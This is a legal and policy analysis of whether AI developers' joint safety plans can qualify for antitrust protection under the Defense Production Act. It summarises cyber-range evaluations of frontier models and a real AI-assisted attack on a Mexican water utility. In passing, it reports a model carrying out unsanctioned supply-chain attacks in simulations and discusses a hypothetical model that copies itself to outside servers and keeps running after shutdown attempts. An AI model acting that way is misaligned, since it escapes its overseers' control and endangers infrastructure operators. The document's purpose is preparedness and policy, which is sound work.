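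AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems.

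AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the cyber ranges "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. These limitations mattered because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had found in March that attacks by the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

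AISI then built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. Models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems, starting without login credentials. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

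Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. AISI disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. Some Windows security features were off, and the software lacked recent patches. An error in the router's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now depend on.

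Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also noted that Zero Energy, the simulated network, may be more secure than many real ones.

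Results on real products are less one-sided. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones.

Company networks also differ from the equipment that opens valves and trips circuit breakers. Booz Allen tested frontier models on an isolated mock factory with real controllers. The models achieved all eight attack objectives, and one run got from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, and they waited for human approval before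 any physical action. Booz Allen sells industrial security services, so an independent repetition would be more persuasive. Researchers at the security company Forescout had more limited success using AI to adapt an attack from one industrial controller to another. The adapted attack worked but needed a lot of expert help, and an attempt to go further ruined the controller, according to TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT*.

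Attackers have used commercial AI models against critical infrastructure at least once, targeting a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico between December 2025 and February 2026. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude on its own identified a system connected to the plant's controls as a possible critical target. The attackers tried to reach the controls and failed. Dragos, the security company that investigated, found that AI had sped up known methods but had not created new ways to attack industrial systems. Attackers also disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states during roughly the same year, but nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

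This evidence is enough to conclude that frontier models increase the danger to poorly defended infrastructure. It does not establish that a model could cause a debilitating loss on its own, because neither the simulations nor the Monterrey case involved sustained damage to a working system that the country depends on. Still, infrastructure protection does not normally require that an attack has already succeeded. The threat argument is weaker on what coordination would achieve and whether coordination counts as protection.

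### Whether coordination would protect infrastructure

Attackers do not need a participating developer's model if they can download a similar one. In mid-2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The gap had been 6 to 10 months in 2025. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's in 2027. An agreement among American developers would therefore delay the danger, and the delay would protect infrastructure only if defenders used the time to fix their systems.

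Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that copying by distillation had helped reduce this lead to 4 to 6 months. Developers might be able to slow copying, and so lengthen the lead, by sharing information about distillation or by initially giving new models only to trusted users. But if several companies have comparable models, a rival can copy whichever one is easiest to reach, so these measures would work much better if the companies acted together.

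Even a useful delay might not count as "protection". On a narrow reading, the word covers work on the infrastructure itself, such as patching a utility's software, guarding its buildings and keeping backups. On a broader reading, it also covers action against the source of a threat. Ordinary usage partly supports the broader reading, because police protect a power plant when they arrest a saboteur on the way there. But better schools might also reduce sabotage, and few people would call them infrastructure protection. The more steps between a restriction on developers and a safer water plant, the weaker the claim that the restriction is protection.

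*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) raises the related objection that the President would struggle to find support in the Act for compulsory vetting of a model with "minimal direct connections to a specific, ongoing national defense effort". A voluntary agreement avoids compulsion, but developers would still have to establish the connection to national defense by stating which systems their plan protects and how.

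### The asset argument

The asset argument has fewer premises, but they are harder to defend:

1. Frontier models, their weights and their data centers are "systems and assets".
2. The country depends on them so heavily that their loss would be debilitating.
3. Safety coordination protects them from degradation or destruction.

The first premise is mostly sound. A data center is a physical asset, and "cyber-based" easily covers a model that people use. The Act has a separate term for critical technology, which suggests that a technology is not infrastructure merely because it is important. This counts against the claim that frontier AI in general is infrastructure, but it has less force against the same claim about a particular model that hospitals or banks rely on every day.

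A more serious problem is that the country may not depend on any single frontier model. If one leading model became unavailable, many customers could switch to a competitor's model or an older version. An unreleased model has no customers, so the argument for treating it as critical infrastructure is weakest during testing and staged release. The argument is stronger for data centers that also run cloud services for banks and hospitals. A facility that only trains new models is not vital in the same sense, because its destruction would deprive the country of future improvements but leave existing services running. This could change as utilities and government agencies build frontier models into their daily operations.

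The third premise often gets the direction of the danger wrong. Testing a model for biological risks protects people but doesn't protect the model itself. Theft also fits the premise poorly, because the original model keeps working after someone copies it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. If so, Anthropic lost part of its lead, but Fable was neither degraded nor destroyed. Copying matters more to the threat argument, because a thief could use the copy to attack infrastructure. The asset argument fits sabotage best, such as an intruder corrupting the weights of a model that hospitals use, or an attack on a major data center.

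### The four plans as infrastructure protection

| Plan | Threat argument | Asset argument |
|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing plan | Good for attacks and model flaws that endanger vital systems | Good for sabotage of widely used models, weak for copying |
| Shared-testing plan | Good for cyber tests, partial for loss of control, weak for biology | Weak, except for tests of resistance to tampering |
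| Staged-release plan | Strongest of the four | Very weak, because nobody yet depends on the model |
| Joint-slowdown plan | Arguable for cyber risks, weak for a general pause | Very weak, because it limits the supposedly vital asset |

**Staged release** is the plan most directly connected to infrastructure because its purpose is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic did something similar on its own with Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from the public and, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, let selected technology vendors use it to find and fix flaws in their software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

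The executive branch already connects early access to AI models with infrastructure security. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to submit powerful models to the government up to 30 days early. It also let developers and agencies choose partners for early access to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure" (quoted in Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The order cannot change the Act's meaning, but officials could cite it to present a staged-release agreement as part of an existing federal effort.

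Unlike the military argument, the infrastructure argument also justifies delaying public release. Infrastructure defenders need the delay because attackers are among the public, so general release ends the defenders' head start. If open-weight developers also need public access to copy a model, a 60-day delay could lengthen their lag from 4–7 months to 6–9 months.

Who receives early access would matter a great deal. Glasswing went to large technology companies, which makes sense because a flaw in their products can affect thousands of utilities. But a small water company may not have the staff to use a frontier model or install fixes quickly, and old industrial equipment can take much longer than 60 days to replace. The June order sets no criteria for choosing partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. If an agreement gave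 early access mostly to the participants' best customers, its claim to protect infrastructure would look like a pretext.

**Information sharing.** The Monterrey case shows why one developer may not see a whole attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the attackers used Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's models to analyze what they collected. If one company had recognized the campaign and reported it, the other could have looked for the same people among its own users. If the target were an American utility, such reporting would be infrastructure protection in a fairly ordinary sense. The plan should identify which incidents it covers, because reports that a model tends to give bad medical advice would not qualify.

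Shared tests of whether a model can break into control systems clearly relate to infrastructure protection, as do some loss-of-control tests. In its list of publications, AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A model with that tendency could damage a utility that nobody had told it to attack. Tests for general deception or resistance to shutdown would need a further argument that the behavior endangers specific systems.

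Biological tests fit less well. The Act's definition of critical infrastructure mentions public health, but only as something harmed when the country loses a vital system. A pandemic harms people first and then leaves hospitals and utilities short of staff. Developers could argue that preventing an outbreak protects hospitals, but by that reasoning almost any public-health measure would count as infrastructure protection. The Act's reference to homeland security supports these tests better where the concern is terrorism.

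A narrow joint slowdown could qualify as critical infrastructure protection. For example, if tests showed that a planned model would probably be able to disable a common type of power-grid controller, developers could agree to wait until manufacturers had repaired the controller. The sample plan instead caps all training until evaluators certify that general safety conditions hold. Loss of control might eventually threaten infrastructure along with everything else, but restricting every large training run is a poor match for the specific danger to infrastructure. Open-weight developers outside the agreement could also continue training, so by the end of a long pause, attackers might have access to the capabilities that the participants had tried to keep from them.

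### A limit on the infrastructure reading

Nearly all infrastructure runs on software, so almost any agreement to make software safer could reduce some risk to infrastructure. If that were enough to qualify, makers of operating systems or web browsers could agree to delay new products and call it national defense. This objection is less worrying for information sharing. Companies that warn one another about a flaw in software that runs power stations are protecting infrastructure, even if they also sell the software to offices. The problem arises when competitors use a remote benefit to infrastructure to justify withholding products from everyone.

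One possible limit is a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Under the June order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A similar threshold would exclude browsers, office software and most AI systems from a Section 708 agreement. But excluded developers could not check a classified measurement. A fixed threshold would also cover more models as the technology improved, and AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Even when a model is dangerous, some restrictions on it may not protect infrastructure.

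A better principle would apply to the restriction as well as the model. Participants would have to identify the vital systems at risk, produce evidence that the models could seriously damage them, and show that each restriction reduced that damage. The restriction would end after defenders had a reasonable chance to act or when the evidence no longer supported it. A 60-day delay could qualify for a model that can break into water-plant controls, but not for one with no unusual cyber ability. The Act does not state this rule, but the rule follows fairly naturally from the words "protection" and "so vital".

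Some serious AI risks would still fall outside the phrase "critical infrastructure protection." The pending bill from Senators Banks and Schiff lists six categories of AI security risk, with critical infrastructure in one and biological weapons and loss of human oversight in others. A bill that Congress has not passed is weak evidence of what the 1950 Act means, but its sponsors evidently did not expect "infrastructure" to cover the other categories.

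## Emergency preparedness without a declared emergency

The Act's definition of national defense also includes "emergency preparedness activities conducted pursuant to title VI" of the Stafford Act. Most of the Stafford Act concerns federal help for states hit by floods, storms and other disasters. Title VI grew out of Cold War civil defense and deals mainly with preparing for disasters. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, administers title VI.

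Title VI could cover some AI risks that the rest of the definition does not, because a disaster under Title VI does not have to be caused by terrorists or disable a system vital to the whole country. But developers would have to show that their work is connected to a government program and prepares for a disaster instead of only trying to prevent one.

### What counts as a hazard and as preparedness

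Section 5195a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code defines a hazard as "an emergency or disaster resulting from" a natural disaster or "an accidental or man-caused event". It defines emergency preparedness as all measures to prepare for a hazard or limit its effects on civilians, deal with the immediate emergency, and make urgent repairs to vital utilities. Congress gave examples of these measures for each stage of a disaster.

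| Stage | Examples in the definition | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Organizations, operational plans, "supporting agreements", research, stockpiles, warning systems, shelters | An agreed procedure for cutting off an escaped model's computing power |
| During | Moving people to shelter, controlling traffic and panic, managing civil communications | Warning utilities about an attack in progress |
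| After | Firefighting, rescue, medical care, urgent repair of vital facilities | Helping a utility find and remove malicious code |

Preparedness therefore includes work done before an emergency happens. For AI developers, the most useful examples are "supporting agreements" and research, because a voluntary agreement could support a government's operational plan and safety testing is a form of research.

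Under this definition, a hazard is an actual or expected disaster, so a worrying test result is not a hazard in itself. The disaster must also affect the civilian population. A rival that copies a commercial model may cost the model's developer a lot of money, but the copying does not create a hazard unless someone is likely to use the copy to harm the public.

### Why developers do not need a declared emergency

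Under section 501 of the Stafford Act (FEMA, *Stafford Act, as Amended, and Related Authorities*, 2019), a governor normally requests an emergency declaration after finding that the state cannot cope alone. The President can declare an emergency without a request if the main responsibility is federal. The declaration makes federal assistance available, initially up to $5 million per emergency.

A major disaster declaration has stricter conditions. The President must find that a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, did severe damage. An AI-driven blackout that involved none of these would probably not be a major disaster, but it could still be a hazard under Title VI, which does not limit the kind of man-caused event.

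The National Emergencies Act governs a separate kind of declaration, which lets a President use powers that other statutes reserve for a national emergency. Preparedness under Title VI does not require any of these declarations.

Opponents could argue from the Stafford Act's general definitions that there is no hazard until the President determines that federal help is needed. A hazard is "an emergency or disaster", and Section 102 defines "emergency" as an occasion when federal help is needed "in the determination of the President". But preparedness includes measures for "anticipated hazards", which people have to take before there is anything for the President to determine. Section 102 also attaches no such condition to the word "disaster" on its own.

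Section 708 does not require an emergency declaration either, though officials must find a possible direct threat. The U.S. Congress specified when an emergency changes the Act's rules. The Act relaxes its conditions for loan guarantees "during a period of national emergency declared by Congress or the President". Section 708 lets the President skip an early consultation with the antitrust authorities when an agreement is needed because of an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". These special rules suggest that Congress expected the Act's ordinary powers to be available at other times.

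Section 708 also gives participants a defense to a breach-of-contract suit if they broke the contract mainly because of action taken "during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. Suppose a developer has promised a bank immediate access to its next model, then joins a staged-release plan that makes the bank wait 60 days. The antitrust defense would not cover the bank's contract claim, and the contract defense probably would not apply without an emergency. Developers would need to check their existing contracts before joining.

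Existing agreements support this reading of Section 708. The Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act* describes longstanding sealift and tanker agreements that keep shipping companies ready to meet sudden military transport needs. Such agreements would be of little use if the government could make them only after a crisis began, although an unrelated national emergency may have been in force when companies joined. The recent nuclear-fuel and munitions efforts also concern future supply.

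The same overview recommends making voluntary agreements before a major incident. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the federal health department prioritized orders for ventilators and N95 masks, and ten suppliers ended up competing for the same filter fabric. FEMA then established a five-year voluntary agreement among manufacturers and distributors of medical supplies. An earlier agreement might have avoided some of this competition.

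### The words "conducted pursuant to title VI"

Congress included "activities conducted pursuant to title VI" in the definition of national defense, rather than "emergency preparedness, as defined in title VI." That wording suggests that someone must be acting under Title VI's authority. A family that stores water before a hurricane is preparing for a hazard, but nobody would normally say that it is acting pursuant to a federal statute. Much the same is true of a developer that tests its own model.

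The structure of Title VI supports this stricter reading. Congress made the federal government, the states and local governments jointly responsible for preparedness, and told FEMA's Administrator to carry out the title. Congress also put no similar condition on "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", the other item in the same sentence of the Act.

Developers could argue for a looser reading of "pursuant to" as "of the kind described in". The 2023 report to the U.S. Congress describes the Act as available for domestic preparedness, response and recovery, without mentioning any requirement that a Title VI program exist first. But that description summarizes the Act's scope, and the looser reading makes the word "conducted" almost redundant.

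The stricter reading still leaves room for agreements among developers, because Section 708 requires an agreement to "help provide for" national defense and does not require the companies' own activities to be national defense. If FEMA runs a program to prepare for AI-related disasters, the program counts as national defense, and a private agreement can qualify by helping it. Private safety work therefore probably needs a federal preparedness program to support, but the developers do not have to be part of it.

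FEMA is the obvious agency to create an emergency preparedness program. FEMA's Administrator may prepare federal plans and programs for this purpose and "sponsor and direct" them. With the President's approval, the Administrator may also delegate responsibilities to other agencies, so the health department could run a program for pandemics and the Department of Energy one for blackouts. Delegation might be necessary because, according to the Virginia overview, FEMA's office for the Act shrank from 60 full-time employees at the end of the Cold War to four when the COVID-19 pandemic began.

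The President once had more direct control over these assignments. President Eisenhower's 1958 reorganization plan, reproduced in notes to the U.S. Code, moved civil-defense functions to the presidency and let him delegate them to any executive agency. In 1994, Congress replaced the old civil-defense provisions with Title VI and named FEMA's head as the responsible official. An agency outside FEMA would therefore be wise to get a written delegation before starting an AI preparedness program. It would need separate authority under Section 708 to sponsor the developers' agreement as well.

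Title VI does not prescribe what a federal program must contain, but it requires states that want money for preparedness staff to have operational plans, an annex for catastrophic incidents, a full-time director or deputy, and a way to inform the public. A credible federal AI program would probably need similar content. It should name the disasters it is preparing for, describe their likely effects on civilians, and assign responsibilities for the response. It should also state what the government needs from developers, because those needs connect the developers' agreement to the program.

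The program would not need "AI" in its title. For example, officials could amend an existing pandemic plan to use information from AI developers. But they could not treat the developers' agreement as the whole program, because the agreement has to support a separate program.

FEMA's radiological preparedness program is a useful model. FEMA collects fees from the companies it regulates and spends them on emergency planning outside nuclear sites. Congress set up the fund in a separate law, so the program does not prove what Title VI permits, but it shows that the government can prepare the public for accidents in one private industry. Planning an evacuation around a reactor is different from designing the reactor so that it does not fail, and the same distinction matters for AI.

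The Title VI route has another advantage. The Stafford Act separately provides that "national defense", as used in the Defense Production Act, includes preparedness activities under Title VI, and this provision does not expire with the Defense Production Act. If Congress let the Defense Production Act's own definitions lapse while Section 708 continued, "national defense" would still explicitly include emergency preparedness. Energy and critical infrastructure would not have this protection.

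### A pandemic, a blackout and an escaped model

If someone used a frontier model to create and release a dangerous pathogen, the outbreak would be a disaster resulting from a man-caused event. An accidental laboratory leak would also qualify. Title VI therefore fits this case better than homeland security or infrastructure protection does.

FEMA's pandemic agreement is a close precedent for cooperation on medical supplies, but AI developers would mainly contribute information. If several companies found in testing that their models could help someone modify a particular family of viruses, a federal program could prepare diagnostic tests and treatments for that family first. Title VI also allows FEMA to buy biological monitoring devices and lend them to states. Reports of suspicious model use might help officials decide where to put the devices.

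An AI-driven power outage would also be a hazard, whether a person caused it deliberately or a model caused it by accident. Because Title VI lacks the "so vital" test for critical infrastructure, a long blackout in one city could qualify even if the country could manage without that city's grid.

Developers could agree in advance to warn utilities about signs of an attack, block the accounts involved and give repair teams priority access to their models. These measures resemble Title VI's examples of warning systems, operational plans and emergency repairs. Title VI refers to repairs of facilities "destroyed or damaged by the hazard", which might exclude a power station that attackers had only switched off. Helping people through the resulting blackout would still count as dealing with the immediate emergency.

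The last case is a model that copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. The escape would probably count as "accidental" if nobody intended it, and "man-caused" is a reasonable alternative because people built and ran the model. Title VI therefore doesn't require describing loss of control as terrorism, which would be hard to do.

However, an escape is not yet a disaster for civilians. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused real harm to a company but would be hard to call a civil disaster. A preparedness program would have to describe how an escaped model might harm the public, such as by disabling hospital systems. Developers could then prepare to limit the damage by agreeing on how to recognize the model's activity, arranging for cloud companies to cut off its computing power, and rehearsing the response. The information-sharing plan's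 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents would be much too long for this purpose.

### Whether preparedness includes prevention

Title VI fits measures that limit the damage from a disaster better than measures that make one less likely. Its definition refers to minimizing "the effects of a hazard", and its examples mostly assume that the disaster will happen. This focus makes sense in a law that grew out of civil defense, since local officials could build shelters but could not stop an enemy attack. Much AI safety work is closer to prevention, because it aims to keep a dangerous model from being built or released.

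Congress used broader language elsewhere. Another part of the Stafford Act provides grants for "disaster preparedness and prevention" and refers to "hazard reduction, avoidance, and mitigation". The Defense Production Act's definition of homeland security includes efforts to "prevent" terrorist attacks. Title VI's definition of preparedness omits similar words, which suggests that Congress did not mean to include every measure that makes a disaster less likely.

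There is a reasonable argument that the definition also covers preventing hazards. It begins with "all those activities and measures", and its lists are only examples. Congress also described Title VI's purpose as "the protection of life and property in the United States from hazards", which could include stopping a hazard at its source. The differences in wording may not have been deliberate, because the grant provision dates from 1974 and Congress adapted Title VI from older civil-defense law twenty years later.

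Still, the narrower reading is more convincing. If anything that reduced the risk of an accident were emergency preparedness, most product-safety rules would qualify. A sensible test is whether a measure would limit the harm if the disaster happened or give the people preparing for it something they need, and some preventive measures would pass it.

| Plan | Counts as preparedness | Harder to justify |
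|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing plan | Alerts that help officials warn or protect the public | Reports of copying that affects only a developer's business |
| Shared-testing plan | Results that tell health agencies or utilities what to prepare for | Tests that only help a developer improve its model |
| Staged-release plan | Early access for responders who need to plan or train | A public delay longer than their preparations require |
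| Joint-slowdown plan | A pause while a federal program completes specific preparations | A cap that lasts until models meet general safety conditions |

The shared-testing plan's requirement to test models before release can serve both prevention and preparedness. The tests may lead a developer to fix a dangerous model, and if the developer also sends the results to a federal program, officials can prepare before the public gets the model. The sample plan requires participants to report the results but doesn't say to whom, so its drafters should specify that the reports go to the agency running the program.

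A joint slowdown depends on a similar argument about time. If health agencies needed four months to stock a new diagnostic test, a four-month pause could help them directly. But the sample plan's cap on training could end without any hospital being better prepared. The plan's sponsors could tie the end of the cap to named public preparations. That would strengthen the plan's claim under Title VI, but it would also make the general slowdown much more like a staged release.

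## Whether holding back AI can serve national defense

A plan that addresses one of the dangers in the definition must also "help provide for" national defense, and the staged-release and joint-slowdown plans would do so by holding back AI. Congress passed the Act so that American industry would make more of what the country needed, so opponents can argue that an agreement to make or sell less falls outside Section 708, whatever its purpose.

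### The argument that only production counts

The heading of Section 708 in the U.S. Code refers to voluntary agreements for "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply" (Justia, *Defense Production Act of 1950*), but a cap on AI training does not expand capacity or supply.

Congress also emphasized production in the Act's opening text. The long title ends with the aim to "facilitate the production of goods and services necessary for the national security". In the findings, Congress wrote that the country's security depends on domestic industry's ability to supply materials and services, and called for more "domestic productive capacity". In the statement of policy, Congress first told agencies to check continuously whether industry can meet defense needs in peacetime and in emergencies.

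The government first used the Act in much this way. Between 1950 and 1954, US aluminum production roughly doubled, from 720,000 to 1.5 million tons a year, according to the Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*.

Under the production-only reading, the definition of national defense lists the ends officials may pursue, but they may pursue them only through production and supply. Companies could agree to make more vaccines for a preparedness program or more transformers to restore a damaged grid, but not to withhold a product, even if the country would be safer without it. Ball and Frazier lend this reading some support when they describe Title VII of the Act, which contains Section 708, as a "potpourri" of provisions meant mostly to help officials administer the rest of the Act. If that is Section 708's role, voluntary agreements can support the Act's production programs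 but not a separate policy of restraint.

### The argument from the operative words

The operative words of Section 708, meaning those that create the legal rule, authorize agreements "to help provide for the national defense" and do not mention production. Congress stated a production requirement elsewhere in the Act when it wanted one. Loan guarantees, for example, must reduce "current or projected shortfalls" of things needed for national defense. Section 708 requires a possible threat but does not require that threat to be a shortage.

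Until 2009, Section 708 contained a production requirement. Agreements had to help provide for the country's defense "through the development of preparedness programs and the expansion of productive capacity and supply", and the expansion had to go beyond what essential civilian demand required. In Section 9 of *111th Congress Public Law 67*, Congress replaced all of this with "national defense". The Code's heading closely follows the deleted words, so it describes the section as it stood before the amendment. Section 9's own heading is "Voluntary agreements and plans of action for national defense".

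This history seriously weakens the production-only reading. Courts normally presume Congress means to change the law when it removes a limit, and a judge who required every agreement to expand production would restore the limit Congress removed.

The same law added homeland security to the definition of national defense, so Congress may have made the amendment only to let companies cooperate on disasters and terrorism without first showing that they would raise output above civilian needs. The amendment does not show that anyone in Congress expected companies to agree to make less. Still, courts apply general words to cases that lawmakers did not foresee, and "help provide for the national defense" is very general.

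"Provide for" has a wider meaning than "provide." Supporters of the production-only reading could point out that to provide something usually means to supply it, but a town can provide for floods by building a wall or by forbidding new houses on the lowest ground.

### How courts treat headings and statements of purpose

The Supreme Court held in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1947) that a heading "cannot limit the plain meaning of the text", although it can help explain an ambiguous word. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had thrown undersized fish overboard to hide them from the authorities, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying any "tangible object". The justices who sided with him concluded that the law did not cover fish, partly because the section's heading referred to the destruction of records.

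Congress wrote the heading in *Yates*, but it probably did not write the one on Section 708. The Code's editors seem to have added that heading, since the government's compilation of the Act prints Section 708 without one but gives the next section a heading. Congress has not enacted Title 50 of the Code as law in its own right, so the original statutes control where the Code differs from them, and the heading is very weak evidence.

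The findings and the statement of policy deserve more weight because Congress enacted them. But courts do not usually let introductory text narrow a clear rule. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an opening phrase about meeting annual contracting goals did not limit the duty that the rest of the sentence imposed. A court is more likely to consult the Act's findings if it considers "help provide for" ambiguous as applied to withholding a product. Courts also tend to read exceptions to antitrust law narrowly.

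Even then, not all of the findings would support increasing production. Congress called for protecting critical infrastructure operations in emergencies. It also asked the government to encourage companies to spread their factories across the country, which would protect industry from attack without raising output. Most usefully for AI developers, it recognized that national defense sometimes requires "the diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use".

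The wider reading is therefore the better interpretation of Section 708's text. The sponsors of an agreement would still have to explain how a restraint contributes to national defense, so not every restraint would be lawful.

### Earlier restraints under the Act

Restraint was part of the Act from the beginning. According to the Hudson Institute, President Truman said the new law let the government "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods that use up critical materials". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* records that the original Title IV also let the government ration consumer goods and seek voluntary cooperation from industry and labor to stabilize prices and wages. Another title covered limits on credit.

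In 1952 Congress prohibited the approval of voluntary credit-control agreements under section 708, and it did not lift the ban until 1969. Congress would not have needed the ban if the section could not cover agreements among lenders to restrict credit. Such agreements are perhaps the closest historical parallel to a joint AI slowdown, since lenders would have been agreeing to supply less of their own product. But the Act had an explicit credit-control program at the time, and it has never had one for limiting AI.

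In 1975 Congress added a separate section, 708A, for agreements on the international allocation of petroleum, and repealed it in 1991. Oil companies could use these agreements to help share out a limited supply without producing more oil. Developers could cite this as another case in which Congress protected cooperation that did not raise output. Opponents could answer that Congress wrote a special section for it.

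In July 2026 President Trump delegated authority under the Act to restrict exports of recoverable critical minerals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Companies may lose foreign sales, but the restrictions are meant to protect domestic supply, because the United States depends heavily on imports of some of these materials. Truman limited civilian goods for a similar reason, since the steel saved by making fewer cars could be used for tanks.

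A joint slowdown would not automatically free resources for defense, because neither the armed forces nor a water company gains a resource when developers leave computing power idle. The benefit would then have to come from the absence of a dangerous model, which is a different justification from the ones behind the restraints on metal, oil and minerals.

### The nuclear-fuel agreement and the munitions determination

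The second Trump administration has used Section 708 twice, and both cases fit the production-only reading comfortably.

| | Nuclear fuel, 2025 | Munitions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Energy | Department of War |
| Problem | A domestic fuel supply chain that needed more resilience | Limited capacity, fragile supply chains, long waits for parts and production bottlenecks |
| What companies may coordinate | Building capacity in mining and milling, conversion, enrichment, fabrication and recycling | Under future agreements, data sharing, responses to shortages and coordinated production |
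| Intended result | More nuclear fuel | More munitions, delivered sooner |

The nuclear-fuel agreement covers the whole supply chain, from mining uranium to recycling used fuel, according to Mondaq. This breadth helps explain why the companies need antitrust protection. A company may hesitate to build an enrichment plant unless it knows that others will convert enough uranium to supply it, but competitors would normally be wary of planning such investments together.

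The munitions case began with a presidential finding, and the agreements were to follow. In Presidential Determination No. 2026-15, dated June 11 and printed in the Federal Register (2026), Trump found that conditions in the munitions industry might impair the country's ability to "produce, sustain, and expand the availability of munitions, missiles, and equipment". The war with Iran had strained American stockpiles. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026) noted that the determination did not explain how the agreements would go beyond the administration's existing work with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. Michael Cadenazzi of the Pentagon said the purpose was "to deliver munitions faster", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions* (2026).

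These cases show how officials use Section 708 when the country is short of something. They are weaker evidence of what the section forbids, because the administration had no reason to test its limits. Older agreements already go somewhat beyond production. The sealift and tanker agreements provide the government with a service without requiring anyone to build a new ship. Developers who wanted protection for a slowdown would be asking the Attorney General and the courts to accept a different kind of agreement from all of these.

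### Infant formula, biofuels and reports on AI

Officials have stretched other parts of the Act to cover purposes much further from the military. In 2001 they used it to keep natural gas flowing to California, although critics blamed the state's energy crisis on bad policy. Senator Phil Gramm warned at the time that politicians could use national security as a pretext to fix their own failures. The Obama administration later used the Act to support biofuels for the Navy, which Senator John McCain called an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority". In 2022 the Biden administration used it to address a shortage of infant formula and expand solar panel production.

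In these examples, officials interpreted national defense generously to increase the supply of gas, fuel, formula and panels. The examples support a broad view of which subjects the Act covers, but they are of limited help to AI developers because they don't show whether an agreement can reduce supply.

Officials have also used the Act to obtain information about threats. Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether industry can support national defense. In 2011 President Obama used it to question telecommunications companies about their networks, and the Commerce Department asked for a detailed account of the foreign-made hardware and software in those networks. The Hudson Institute connects these demands to growing concern about Chinese cyber-espionage, a concern that had little to do with shortages.

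President Biden relied on the same title of the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Section 4.2 required AI companies to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. The order presented these duties as a way "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". Biden's lawyers evidently tried to express a safety policy in terms of supply.

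The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for limited government, rejected this justification. Its *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argues that even infant formula had a clearer connection to national defense than AI did, and that nobody had shown that the feared biological and cyber risks were feasible. It also objects that neither the industry nor Congress had agreed on what "safe" AI meant, so officials would decide and could turn reporting into a licensing system. Ball and Frazier add that the government normally uses its information-gathering power to find weak points in supply chains.

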